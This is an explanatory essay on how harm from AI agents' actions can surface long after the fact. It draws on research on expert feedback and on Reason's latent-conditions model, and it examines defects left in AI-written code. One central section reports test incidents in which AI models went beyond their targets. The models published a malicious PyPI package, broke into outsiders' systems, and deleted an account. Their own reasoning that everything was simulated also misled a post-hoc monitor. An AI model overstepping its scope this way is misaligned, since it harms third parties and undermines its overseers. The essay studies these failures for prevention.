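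Asking for approval before each action can cause what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users who see one request after another stop paying close attention. Anthropic's data on Claude Code only partly fit this pattern, since experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often.

In the laboratory, the evidence of each error existed on the first day, and a reviewer with enough time and knowledge could have found it. But a reviewer on 2 March could not have found the abuse of the access key, however much they read. In a case like that, the reviewer has to know which kinds of action tend to end badly, which people usually learn from experience.

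### Why delay stops reviewers from becoming skilled

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing schools of thought about expert intuition, and worked together to find out when it deserves trust. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, arrived at two conditions:

1. The environment contains valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what an expert can perceive and what happens next.
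2. The expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions. They could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and the tests then confirmed it. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein think that nobody can develop skill at predicting political events far ahead, because there are no adequate cues to learn.

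A person who approves an agent's actions may well meet the first condition, since keys that never expire are riskier than keys that do. But late effects prevent the reviewer from meeting the second. Suppose a reviewer approves ten actions a day, 0.2% of them faulty, and leaves the job after two years of 250 working days each. That reviewer has made 5,000 approvals, including ten faulty ones. If news of each fault takes 266 days to reach the reviewer, as in the access key example, the reviewer hears of about six before leaving. This assumes that the firm traces every fault and tells the reviewer who approved it.

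The reviewer also gets plenty of misleading feedback. Thousands of times, the data export works again within minutes of the approval. Kahneman and Klein call environments "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from experience in them. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had a feel for which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer of agents does not cause the harm in this way, but does see quick success after nearly every approval, including the faulty ones.

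Reviewers learn even less when they block an action, because nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. An overcautious reviewer therefore has no way to discover the mistake.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without noticing where their skill ends. Finance professionals, for example, may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An engineer could be excellent at judging whether a repair will work today and no better than a novice at judging whether it will cause a breach next year. The engineer might feel equally confident in both judgements, but confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy.

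Instead of relying on intuition, reviewers can follow a rule, such as never approving a key without an expiry date. Kahneman and Klein's evidence supports this. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with simple mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Rules have also largely replaced the judgement of loan officers, who had to pick out the few borrowers who would default.

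Reviewers can also learn cues that others have extracted from old cases. Researchers who interviewed the nurses turned the warning signs into a training programme for new staff. A firm could do the same with past incidents, showing its reviewers old actions together with their eventual outcomes so that they get immediate feedback in training.

A statistical rule needs similar cases with known outcomes, and conditions that stay much the same. If a new kind of action takes a year to show its effects, a firm has no known outcomes to use for the first year, and by then its agents may be doing something else. Delay therefore hinders review most for new kinds of action, because nobody has yet written a rule for them.

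Reviewers can also lose skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents. If developers train new models on approvals from reviewers who have lost skill, the reviewers' mistakes enter the training signal, as they do with other ratings given too early.

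### Experiments with delayed feedback

The beer game, a management exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how people cope when their actions take weeks to have an effect. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, and an order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. The players may not talk to each other about the game.

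*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published as a journal article in 1989) analysed games played by students and executives. Customer orders rose from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week, and nothing else changed. The average team still ran up ten times the cost of a benchmark, a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. The swings in orders grew at each step up the supply chain, and the factory's production orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28 in response to an increase of four.

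Sterman fitted each player's orders to a rule that, in simplified form, is

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·beer already on order).

Here α is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the beer on its way that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, so they behaved as if about two thirds of the beer on its way did not exist. They kept ordering until it all arrived, and then cut their orders sharply. Most of them blamed outside events for the swings.

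Given these results, managers who correct an agent based on old reports seem less likely to remember the corrections they have already made. The players had their own past orders written on a sheet in front of them and still failed to account for them. A firm might also misplace blame, as the players did, by attributing a rise in breaches to bolder attackers when the cause is its own approvals from eight months earlier.

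Sterman analysed only 11 of 48 games (44 players) because the records of the others contained too many accounting errors. The discarded teams were probably no more careful than the rest, so the selection is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem. A bigger weakness is that the game combines delay with several other difficulties, such as not knowing what customers want, so its results can't show how much of the damage comes from delay.

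Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, dealt with this by varying the length of the delay and the strength of the feedback in a simpler inventory task. People did worse as delays grew longer and the side effects of their own decisions grew stronger. Diehl's earlier experiment, *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), also found that stronger feedback worsened performance, but could not show that the length of the delay had any effect.

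Researchers also disagree about whether practice helps. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), people repeated a simulated market task and improved on average, but complex feedback harmed their performance as much as before. Fu and Gonzalez found that people got significantly better at the beer game with repeated practice. People in both studies could play again straight away, but a reviewer whose mistakes take eight months to surface gets about three rounds of feedback in two years.

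Experience can even make people perform worse. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had managers and members of the public run a simulated service firm. The managers trusted their prior beliefs more, and did worse than the public when the simulation did not match those beliefs. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports that longer delays pushed people towards strategies with quick returns, even when much better ones were available. A reviewer gets this kind of quick return by approving an action that fixes a problem today but may cause a breach next year.

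Some kinds of help may improve people's decisions more than telling them more about the outcome. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, which broadly means information about how the task works and how they were making their decisions, did best, and those who got guidance in advance came second. Firms could use both kinds of help to train reviewers without waiting for late outcomes, although the trainer must already understand how the task works.

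### Judging a decision by its result

Once reviewers know the outcome of a decision, it can distort their judgement of the decision itself. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision maker had known, and then revealed the result. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well, such as when a patient survived an operation the doctor had chosen to perform. Students who were asked whether the result should count felt that it should not, but it still affected their ratings.

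A reviewer is sometimes right to judge a decision by its result. Suppose half of a firm's approvals are careful and half are careless, and that harm follows 1% of the careful ones and 5% of the careless ones. Out of 1,000 approvals, 30 lead to harm, and 25 of those were careless. If a reviewer knows nothing about how a colleague reached a decision, harm is therefore evidence of carelessness. If the record shows what the colleague knew and considered, as it did for Baron and Hershey's students, the result is no further evidence of how good that decision was. It may still show that the firm underestimated the risk, which is useful for the next decision.

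In the same example, starting reviews only after harm creates a bigger problem. The firm would investigate five careful approvals and might punish the people responsible for them, but it would never look at the 475 careless ones that caused no harm. A firm can avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of approvals, and by having the late reviewer rate each decision before learning how it turned out.

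### What to record at the time of the action

Someone reviewing a decision after its effects appear needs a record from the time of the decision to judge it by what people knew then. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to find out why an agent caused harm. The list includes the prompts, the outside information the model received, its written reasoning, its actions with timestamps, the exact version of the model, and the state of each tool before and after use. The version matters because investigators may have to rerun the agent under the same conditions. The written reasoning is useful, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

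Their list is meant for explaining the agent's behaviour. To judge the person who approved the action, the firm should also keep

- what the approval screen displayed
- which alternatives the reviewer considered
- the reviewer's forecast, as a probability with a date.

The engineer in the access key example might have written "2% chance that someone abuses this key within a year". One abused key would not prove that forecast wrong, but if the engineer gives the same forecast for 1,000 keys and outsiders abuse 60 of them, the forecasts were three times too low. Written forecasts also make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the danger was obvious.

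Writing a forecast for every action would bring back approval fatigue, so a firm would have to reserve forecasts for the few kinds of action whose effects may come late.

### How long the evidence lasts

Records have to be kept until someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police in its own test logs after 72 days, so it would already have deleted the evidence if it had kept those logs for only 30 days.

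Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. This works for harm that appears quickly, but when an effect appears late, the initial period ends before anyone has a reason to extend it. For late effects, their other suggestion is more useful, which is to keep logs longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

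The EU's AI Act requires both the providers of high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An agent that repairs data exports would probably not qualify as high-risk.

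Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Under the postponed timetable, the six-month minimum does not bind anyone in 2026.

Even if the six-month minimum for keeping logs applied to the access key, it would be too short. A log from 2 March could lawfully be deleted on 2 September, two months before the outsider used the key and 82 days before an engineer looked for the log. The engineer might still be able to trace the key to the agent from the key's creation date, but could not find out what the agent had read or what the person supervising it had seen.

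People harmed by a product have much longer to go to court. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and sets three time limits for their claims.

| Rule | Length | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Default log storage at Anthropic (2025) | 30 days | the model produces the output |
| Minimum for high-risk logs, AI Act | 6 months | the system creates the log |
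| Time to sue, Product Liability Directive | 3 years | the person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| Final limit, same directive | 10 years | the product goes on the market |
| Final limit for latent personal injury | 25 years | the product goes on the market |

The three-year period suits late effects well because it starts only once the person could reasonably have connected the damage to the product. The final limits leave less time than they appear to, since they run from the product's release rather than from the agent's action. If a company releases an agent in 2027 and the agent makes a harmful mistake in 2035, only two years of the ten-year limit remain, unless a substantial modification has restarted it. The 25-year limit is for people who could not sue within ten years because their injury was slow to appear. It might help someone who develops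 lung disease 12 years after a defective agent switched off a building's air filters.

These rules cover only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which has the ten-year limit but no extension for latent injury. The new directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. The customers whose records the outsider copied would probably have no claim under it, because copying does not destroy or corrupt the data. They might have one under privacy law.

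A claimant can therefore have a valid claim for ten or 25 years after the relevant log is gone. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence that it still has, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or its causal role, but the claimant must show that it is likely, which is hard without any record of what the agent did.

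Keeping everything for 25 years would be expensive and put a lot of private information at risk. A firm could instead keep a short record of each action that changed something outside the agent, with the prompt and the approval that led to it, and delete the rest. In the 98-step run where an agent renamed its own chat account, that would have meant keeping two steps.

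## Latent conditions and active failures in the work of AI agents

Even with a complete record of an agent's actions, an investigator has to decide which ones mattered. When harm appears late, a decision from months earlier may matter more than the last mistake before the damage. In the access key example, the outsider's download did the damage in November, but the agent's repair in March made the download possible. The British psychologist James Reason developed a way of describing such cases after a series of industrial disasters in the 1980s.

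### Reason's distinction

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated two ways in which people contribute to accidents:

- An active failure is an error or a violation of the rules that has an immediate bad effect. Pilots, train drivers, control room staff and other front-line operators usually commit it.
- A latent failure is a decision or action whose harmful consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until an active failure, a technical fault or unusual conditions set them off. It usually comes from designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff.

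Reason later replaced "latent failure" with "latent condition" on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall. *Good and bad reasons*, a history of Reason's models by Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), explains that a decision can create such a condition without being an error. Reason also stressed in his 1997 book that all organizations have latent conditions, according to *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a chapter of a safety management textbook.

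One of Reason's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. The active failure was that the ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge.

The latent conditions were much older. Reason mentions an overworked, understaffed crew and strong pressure from managers to keep to the schedule. The bow was also low in the water that day because of an unusually high tide and a dock that did not suit the ship. Managers had earlier turned down captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. That decision did no harm as long as somebody closed the doors before each departure.

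In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) used slices of Swiss cheese to picture how active failures and latent conditions combine. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, a procedure or a trained nurse, and has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Active failures usually open holes briefly, while latent conditions can leave them open for years. Latent conditions also make active failures more likely, for example by making staff tired or rushed.

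If three layers each have a hole 10% of the time, and the holes are independent, a hazard gets through all three one time in a thousand. A latent condition that keeps one hole permanently open raises this to one time in a hundred, and people may not notice because the other two layers still stop nearly everything.

Reason concluded that organizations should concentrate on latent conditions, because people can find them before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to predict. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even as people swat them, and latent conditions to the swamps where mosquitoes breed.

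Reason also estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes that an industry body had identified in reports on 180 events at nuclear plants. But that figure seems to count only failures to follow procedures. These made up 16% of the human performance problems, which made up 52% of all causes. The figure would leave out an operator's mistake that investigators attributed to poor training. The data are therefore better evidence that upstream causes are common than that operators rarely start accidents.

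### Three parts an agent can play

An AI agent can commit an active failure, leave a latent condition, or trigger one that people left. These cases can be distinguished by asking two questions about an action and a particular harm.

1. After the action, did the harm still need something else to happen, such as an attack, a breakdown or a later decision? If so, the agent left a latent condition.
2. If not, would the action have been harmless if the system had been in the state that the people in charge believed it was in? If so, the agent set off a condition that was already there. If not, the action was an active failure in its own right.

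| The agent's part | Example | Did the harm need a later event? | Harmless if the system had been as people believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits an active failure | Told to delete one customer's record, the agent deletes all of them. | No | No |
| Leaves a latent condition | The agent creates an access key that never expires. | Yes | Question does not arise |
| Sets off a condition that people left | The agent empties a test database as instructed. An engineer had connected it to the live system by mistake, and real orders disappear. | No | Yes |

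The later event that triggers a latent condition can be a scheduled one. For example, an agent that turns off the renewal of a domain name creates a latent condition that the expiry date will trigger. This is easier to manage than a permanent key because the firm can look up the date.

An investigator can use the questions to sort causes, but not to assign blame. An agent whose action triggers harm from somebody else's mistake may have acted reasonably, or it may have ignored plain warnings. The answers can differ for two harms from the same action, so the investigator has to first choose which harm to ask about.

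Agents can leave at least three kinds of latent conditions. One is a permission, such as the access key. Another is a dependency, which is outside software that a program relies on. For example, an agent might write installation instructions that include an optional Python package that does not exist. Anyone can later register that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and publish malicious code under it. The next person to follow the instructions will then install that code.

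The third form is a stored note. Suppose an agent has trouble connecting to a partner's server and writes in a shared file that the server's security certificate has expired and that it is safe to skip the certificate check. The partner renews the certificate a week later, but the note stays in the file. Six months later, another run of the agent reads the note, skips the check and sends customer data to an impostor. "Condition" describes the note better than "failure" because the agent was right when it wrote it.

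James Reason expected latent conditions to come mainly from people far from the front line, and thought people higher up in an organization had more opportunity to create them. An agent with broad permissions can redesign a system and operate it within the same few minutes, so a firm cannot tell from the agent's job whether its mistakes will show immediately or lie dormant.

### The four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

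In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a target machine and find a secret called the flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left a route to the open internet. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

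| Model | What led it beyond the target | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found login details that gave it access to the internet. | It published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. | The session timed out. |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. | It broke into an unrelated organization's system and downloaded files. | It recognized a real company's name and stopped. |
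| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target. | In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. | The company's system stopped responding. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by giving it another machine's network address. | It gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's details. | It used up its token budget. |

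The open route was the main latent condition. The early version of Opus 4.6 got out through it in January 2026. The internal research model got out the same way, and its reasoning gives the date as June. If that date is right, the route stayed open for about five months. The open route did no known harm in runs where the model kept to its target.

There were other latent conditions. None of the prompts defined which systems were part of the exercise. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products. This is standard in such tests, because testers cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to do so. In the January case, the model recognized that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

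A working way to quit the task might have prevented that incident. Anthropic added a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, then replayed the internal research model's run from the point where its target shut down. The model used the command within four turns in every replay. However, it is a different model, and the new instructions also invited it to stop.

The active failures were the attacks, and their consequences followed quickly. Outside machines installed the PyPI package soon after the model published it, and PyPI removed it within an hour. But Anthropic did not trace the upload to its own test until it searched its records in July.

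The detection delay was much longer for the January incident. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones and missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. It contained the January incident, which had happened about seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

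By the two questions above, the models triggered a condition that people had left in place. If the machines had been offline, the same commands would not have reached anyone outside the test. But the models also created new conditions. The internal research model put a remote-control script on an outsider's system, and the early version of Opus 4.6 changed another system's settings to make it easier to enter. Either change could help a later intruder until somebody reverses it.

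Traces of one run can also mislead a later one. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" on the real company's system. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", the name for this sort of exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created the accounts. They could make a real company's website look like part of the exercise to a model looking for a flag.

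### The models' own reasoning

Anthropic's first report, on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything they could reach was simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models were also at fault. Their reasoning was biased towards reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

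The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. In replays from the point where it committed to the malicious package, the model said the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when it had stronger evidence that the systems were real. It went ahead in roughly 45% of replays either way.

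Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays from Anthropic's assessment, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope in the prompt might therefore have stopped this attack.

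Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 just before a harmful step to touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. A rule given at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end.

The models' reasoning, like the ferry crew's mistakes, had earlier causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. Staff worried that this training made the model lazy and found the version without it more usable, so Anthropic released that version. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour, although it found no single root cause. The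 decision fits Reason's description of a latent condition, because it looked sensible to the designers who made it and did its damage later and elsewhere.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline, but disconnecting them would not have changed the models. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the simulation program was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that nothing was real.

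### How often to inspect

Protections that fail silently are a standard problem in safety engineering. A broken fire alarm looks like a working one until there is a fire, so engineers test alarms at regular intervals. A firewall rule that keeps an agent offline, or a monitor that is supposed to stop the agent, can fail in the same way and needs the same regular testing.

Suppose a protection fails at random at a constant rate λ, and inspectors test it every T years and repair any fault at once. The chance that it has failed by time t after an inspection is

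1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

where the approximation holds if λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one inspection to about λT just before the next, so its average is

average chance that the protection is down ≈ λT/2.

If λ is 0.1 a year, or one failure every ten years on average, yearly inspection leaves the protection down 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. Quarterly inspection cuts this to 1.25%, or less than five days. A fault stays hidden for half an inspection interval on average, which is about six months if inspections are yearly and six and a half weeks if they are quarterly. Multiplying the fault rate by this average time gives λT/2 again, which is Little's law applied to the number of hidden faults.

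For a configuration error like Anthropic's, the interval between inspections can be far shorter. A script could try to contact a public website before each run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. With runs of up to 34 hours and the same λ, the protection would be down only about 0.02% of the time. Checking before the first run also matters because the formula assumes that the protection works on the first day, and a route that is open from the beginning stays open until the first inspection, however rarely faults arise later. The script would have to run from every machine the model could reach, because the internal research model got out through its targets.

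The formula also assumes that every inspection finds every fault. Suppose that quarterly inspections find only 70% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul every five years. The average chance that the protection is down becomes

0.7 × (0.1 × 0.25)/2 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 5)/2 ≈ 8%.

That is worse than a thorough inspection once a year. Nearly all of the 8% comes from faults that the quarterly inspections miss, so inspecting monthly would barely help. Anthropic's first search had this weakness, since repeating it would have missed the same transcripts.

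Firms with two layers of protection should inspect them at different times. If a firm inspects both on the same day, both layers are most likely to be down just before that inspection, even if their faults are independent. The average chance that both are down is then (λT)²/3, where λ is each layer's fault rate and T is the time between inspections. With yearly inspections and λ = 0.1 per year, this is 0.33%. Inspecting one layer in January and the other in July lowers the chance to 5(λT)²/24, or 0.21%, for the same amount of work.

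### Can anything count as latent after the event?

Investigators who look back far enough from an accident will always find old decisions that somebody could have made differently, and any of these can then look like a cause. In 1990, Reason warned that his idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, and that it needed general warning signs with a proven link to accidents.

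By 1997 James Reason was worried about how investigators were using the idea of latent conditions. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. They also quote a later paper by Young and colleagues, who feared a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where someone at the front line had simply made a mistake.

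A comparison group would help to separate real causes from conditions that are merely common. Suppose investigators find a forgotten permanent key at 90% of firms that have suffered a breach. If 85% of other firms have one too, finding such a key at a firm raises the odds of a breach by only about 6%. If only 30% of other firms have one, it triples the odds. Accident reports rarely include the rate at other firms, because nobody investigates the firms where nothing went wrong. A firm can also guard against hindsight bias by listing in advance the conditions it considers dangerous, then checking whether harm came from any of them.

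The Swiss cheese model is hard to refute. James Reason accepted this and said he had never meant it as a scientific model that a single experiment could reject. People who use the model also understand it differently. In a survey of health professionals that Larouzee and Le Coze describe, only 30% recognized that an active error is one of the holes.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The main rival to Reason's account is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. According to Psych Safety's summary of the work, explaining accidents as chains of events has two problems. Investigators choose where to stop tracing the chain, and such explanations are poorly suited to accidents in which every component worked as designed. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that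 accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

In STAMP, safety is a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback, and decides what to do next using its own model of the process. Accidents happen when this loop does not keep the process within safe limits, for example because the controller's model is wrong.

Suppose a firm's security agent closes any account that nobody has used for 30 days, as the firm's policy requires. A finance agent moves the quarterly tax filing to a separate account, as the auditors recommended. The security agent closes that account a month later, and two months after that the filing fails. Both agents did what they should, and no defence was broken. An investigator could call the 30-day rule a latent condition, but only in hindsight, because it was a good rule until the filing moved. An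 investigator using STAMP would ask why the finance agent had no information about the rule and why the security agent had none about the account's purpose.

Leveson also objects that the Swiss cheese model treats the layers of defence as independent. Anthropic's incidents show how layers can fail together. One of the company's monitors reads a model's reasoning and actions after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same bias that led the model to attack had also weakened the monitor, so multiplying the two layers' failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk.

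Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason, arguing that his critics attack only the simple drawing of 2000 and ignore his other versions, one of which includes feedback. They also point out that his model covers the whole organization up to its senior managers, and that some of the criticism may have commercial motives, since both sides have sold consulting services. This is a fair defence of Reason, but the drawing, which has only slices and holes, still can't represent two agents that are each safe alone but harmful together.

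Investigators of AI agents have to choose between such pictures, and the choice influences what they find. The framework of Ezell and colleagues is close to Reason's. They draw on methods from other industries, including the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. For agents, they propose three categories:

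- System factors come from development, such as training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or misleading information.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

In the January incident, the faulty exit command was a system factor, and the unreachable target and the open route to the internet were contextual factors. The agent made a cognitive error when it treated a stranger's computer as part of the exercise. That mistake came at the end of the chain of causes. When an agent leaves a latent condition, its mistake comes near the start of the chain, so investigators must also ask what later triggered the condition and why nobody had found it.

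### Finding the condition before the outcome

Despite these criticisms, Reason's distinction is useful for late effects because people can often observe a latent condition long before its outcome. If the firm in the access key example had checked every week for permanent keys, it would have found the agent's key within seven days and had at least 238 days of the consequence delay left to revoke it.

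Reason also distinguished general types of failure from single instances, which he called tokens. Revoking one key removes a token, whereas preventing agents from creating keys without an expiry date removes the type, so the firm doesn't have to find future ones. The firm could also require each stored note to carry a date after which later runs must recheck it, and could let agents install dependencies only from an approved list.

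All of these measures work only if someone knows in advance what a dangerous condition looks like. The biased reasoning of Anthropic's models was a harder case. The company had described milder forms of it in published reports on earlier models, but had not tracked the problem closely or measured it across training runs until it analysed these incidents.

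## How long defects in AI-written software stay hidden

Software provides some of the best data on latent conditions because developers keep a dated record of every change. Most projects use Git, a program that records each set of changes as a commit, along with its author and time. A researcher who finds the commits that introduced and removed a defect can calculate how long it lasted.

### Tracking 464,900 issues in AI-written code

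Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked defects in code from AI tools. They identified the tools' commits by the signatures some tools leave, such as an Anthropic email address in the author field or a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author. They searched public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub from January 2024 to March 2026 for these signatures and kept projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. This gave them 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories, written with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin.

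The signatures seem reliable, since two of the researchers checked 99 commits by hand and found every attribution correct. But the sample leaves out AI-written code that developers committed under their own names, and some of the signed commits also contain human edits.

The researchers then ran static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, on each changed file just before and just after the commit. A warning counted as a new issue if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same issue in the latest version of the repository, matching the type of warning and the surrounding code because edits shift line numbers.

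About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and they introduced 484,366 issues in total. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, such as the use of an undefined variable, and 4.7% were security issues. The researchers could track 464,900 of the issues, and 105,364 of those (22.7%) were still in the latest version.

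| Time since the AI commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that survive hardly depends on their age. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, fast enough to leave only 21% of those under three months old, far fewer than 1% would remain after six months. Developers seem to remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest alone. This reading is tentative because the age groups come from different projects and different versions of the tools.

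The maintainers of ArchiveBox fixed a Claude-written error handler within hours, while an undefined variable that Devin left in the program Firecrawl lasted 42 days. In December 2024, Devin also wrote a web request with no time limit, which can hang forever if the other server does not answer. The defect was still there when the researchers looked in 2026.

The AI commits also fixed old issues. They removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). However, they introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 for every one they fixed, so they must have fixed roughly 15,000, for a net increase of about 7,500.

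Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, so their results don't show that AI tools write less secure code than people do. So many developers use AI without leaving a trace that the researchers could not build a reliable human-only sample.

### What survival leaves out

An issue can survive for years without harming anyone. In one project, Copilot wrote a command in a form that lets an attacker run other commands, but only if text from an outsider reaches it. Liu and colleagues count such patterns as security issues whether or not anyone could exploit them at the time. Their tools also raise false alarms, and in a hand-checked sample of 99 issues, about 14% were not real problems.

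An issue also counts as resolved when developers delete or rewrite the whole file containing it, so a resolved issue was not necessarily repaired. An issue that lasted 42 days may have caused failures before it disappeared. Firecrawl's undefined variable, for example, would have caused one each time someone ran that part of the program.

The overall survival rate of 22.7% may also depend heavily on a few very large commits, because commits with any issues introduced about 17 on average. The published accuracy figures imply that the tracking program classed 45 of the 99 hand-checked issues as surviving, which is twice the overall rate. The sample came from a small set of commits, so issues in a typical commit may survive more than 22.7% of the time.

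A security flaw can harm users only while they run a version that contains it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption software, therefore measures users' exposure from the release of the flawed version, not from when a programmer wrote the flaw. It treats the time from that release until the patch comes out as a lower bound, because many users install patches late.

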